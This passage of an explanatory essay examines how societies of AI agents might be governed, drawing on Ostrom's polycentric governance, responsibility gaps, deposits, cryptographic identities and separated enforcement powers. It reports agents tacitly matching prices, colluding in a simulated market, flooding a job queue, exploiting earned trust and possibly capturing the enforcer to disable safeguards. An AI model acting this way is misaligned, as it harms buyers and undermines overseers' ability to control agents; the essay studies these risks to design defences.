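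The argument for limits rests on Dochkina's experiments, in which agents with almost complete autonomy did worst and those that worked in a fixed order did best. However, the limit that helped was the order of work, which looks like a coordination setting and so would seem to fall in the constitution's third ring, where the agents could remove it. They might decide to keep it after running their tests, but only if the measures in the second ring capture what matters. The experiments did not vary who set the mission or approved the measures, and Dochkina describes the constitution as a theoretical model that still needs testing.

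### Many centres of authority

*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without private ownership of the resource or a central authority. A common view was that one or the other was needed to prevent overuse. Ostrom compared these communities with others that had failed. In the lasting cases, the users generally helped to make the rules, monitored each other, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. They also had easy ways to settle disputes.

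Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which overlapping centres of authority each have some independence. In studies of American police, she and her colleagues found that the best scale depended on the job. Small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories worked better when departments shared them.

Several writers now apply these ideas to AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the third setting, any governance emerges polycentrically, and many of the necessary controls are ones that no single organisation can implement.

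Having many centres does not guarantee good government. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions*, a Tech Policy Press article by Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, recommends a polycentric approach but describes today's polycentric AI governance as weak. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The platforms would meet Ostrom's conditions on rules and monitoring, but not the one on settling disputes. He prefers an arrangement in which different institutions hold different powers.

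In the Noema essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that good agents alone are not enough. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats may turn back next time. Norms, reputations and laws restrain people, but agents have no such "social fabric" yet. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the behaviour of individual models.

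Tomašev and colleagues cite an Ostrom-inspired experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which groups of language-model agents shared a common resource that they could exhaust. Only the strongest models sustained it, and they did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now old, and the experiment tested whether agents could cooperate but did not test whether overlapping authorities would have helped them.

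### When a group can answer for itself

If a group of agents does harm, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one person's decision. The philosopher Christian List calls this a responsibility gap. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, he says that a group counts as an agent in its own right only if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not.

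The shop's five agents might count as a group agent by this standard, since they share a record of the code, a goal and the means to release a fix. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue look more like the crowd, because each pursued its own job. Connecting agents is therefore not enough to make them a group agent.

List sees company law as a template. A court can hold a company liable and make it pay compensation even when no employee is personally at fault. But he asks what the equivalent penalty would be for an AI system, which may have no assets to lose. Two possible answers in the DeepMind proposals are a deposit and a verified link to a legal owner. Either would give a victim a way to claim compensation, but neither determines how to divide the blame when agents with different owners cause harm together.

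### Prices that nobody agreed

A market protects buyers only if sellers compete, but Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices even without a private channel. A study that Baronchelli cites found that small changes to innocent-looking instructions can also affect how far language-model sellers raise prices. Competition can also fail because a market of ten copies of one model may contain little more independent judgement than a single copy.

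Tomašev and colleagues reply that monitors could search trading records for signs of price-fixing and confiscate the deposits of those responsible. This is difficult when sellers follow each other's public prices, because there may be no agreement to find. A public record of every trade would help auditors but also make prices easier to match.

*Institutional AI* (2026) provides some evidence that enforcement works. It compared three versions of a simulated market in which agents could collude by dividing the trade among themselves. The first had no governance, the second only told agents in their prompts not to collude, and the third enforced published rules while the market ran and kept a log that nobody could rewrite. Agents colluded less in the third version than in either of the others. So a constitution may do little if it is only text in a prompt.

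### Reputations that agents can abandon

Reputation works in a village partly because people expect to meet again. Anthropic points out that agents start with no reputation to lose, and that an operator can copy or repurpose them at will. A cheat could return under a new name, or one person could mount a Sybil attack, creating thousands of identities to claim a larger share of a resource.

Henry (2026) is more optimistic in *Cooperation Is Emergent*. He cites Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The winning program began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's last move. Henry argues that agents that deal with each other for years and keep records would have similar reasons to cooperate. But in Anthropic's version of the game, agents that could communicate all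 settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their rewards.

The DeepMind researchers propose giving each agent a lasting identity through a cryptographic key tied to its verified owner. Trusted issuers could also sign credentials that record the agent's past work, and some benefits could require proof that a unique human is behind it. These measures would make a bad record harder to escape, but a good record might no longer apply if the owner changed the model or prompt behind the same key. The scheme, like the credibility scores that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested, also lets an agent earn trust honestly and then exploit it. The owner's reputation may therefore be more useful than the agent's.

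### The enforcer as a new centre

Somebody has to run the identity register, judge misconduct and seize deposits. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their design needs some centralised enforcement, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. Whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

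Supporters of these designs reply, first, that agents could do more of the work themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that if agents made bargaining cheap, they could reach many more private agreements. A dispute over a neighbour's noisy leaf blower might then need a deal instead of a ban. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes some older multi-agent systems in which an agent that caught another breaking a formal rule could punish it directly. But a deal still needs enforcement if one side breaks it, and agents that punish each other can make mistakes. In Zakir and colleagues' robot swarm, members voted out some robots that were working properly.

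Another reply is to keep the enforcer separate and limit what it can do. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes rules that bind every agent, regardless of who built it, and are harder to change than ordinary rules. A simulation of the building, independent of the agents, would enforce them. Such an enforcer could block a dangerous action without assigning tasks to the agents. It would still be a single point of failure for safety, but its narrower role should make it easier to check.

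A third approach is to divide power. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for agent economies, and Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have authority to investigate and intervene. Under the Byzantine generals bound, a panel of overseers that must agree on a verdict through ordinary messages needs at least four members to withstand the capture of one. A direct test would let an attacker take over one overseer and check whether the others can still stop the harm.
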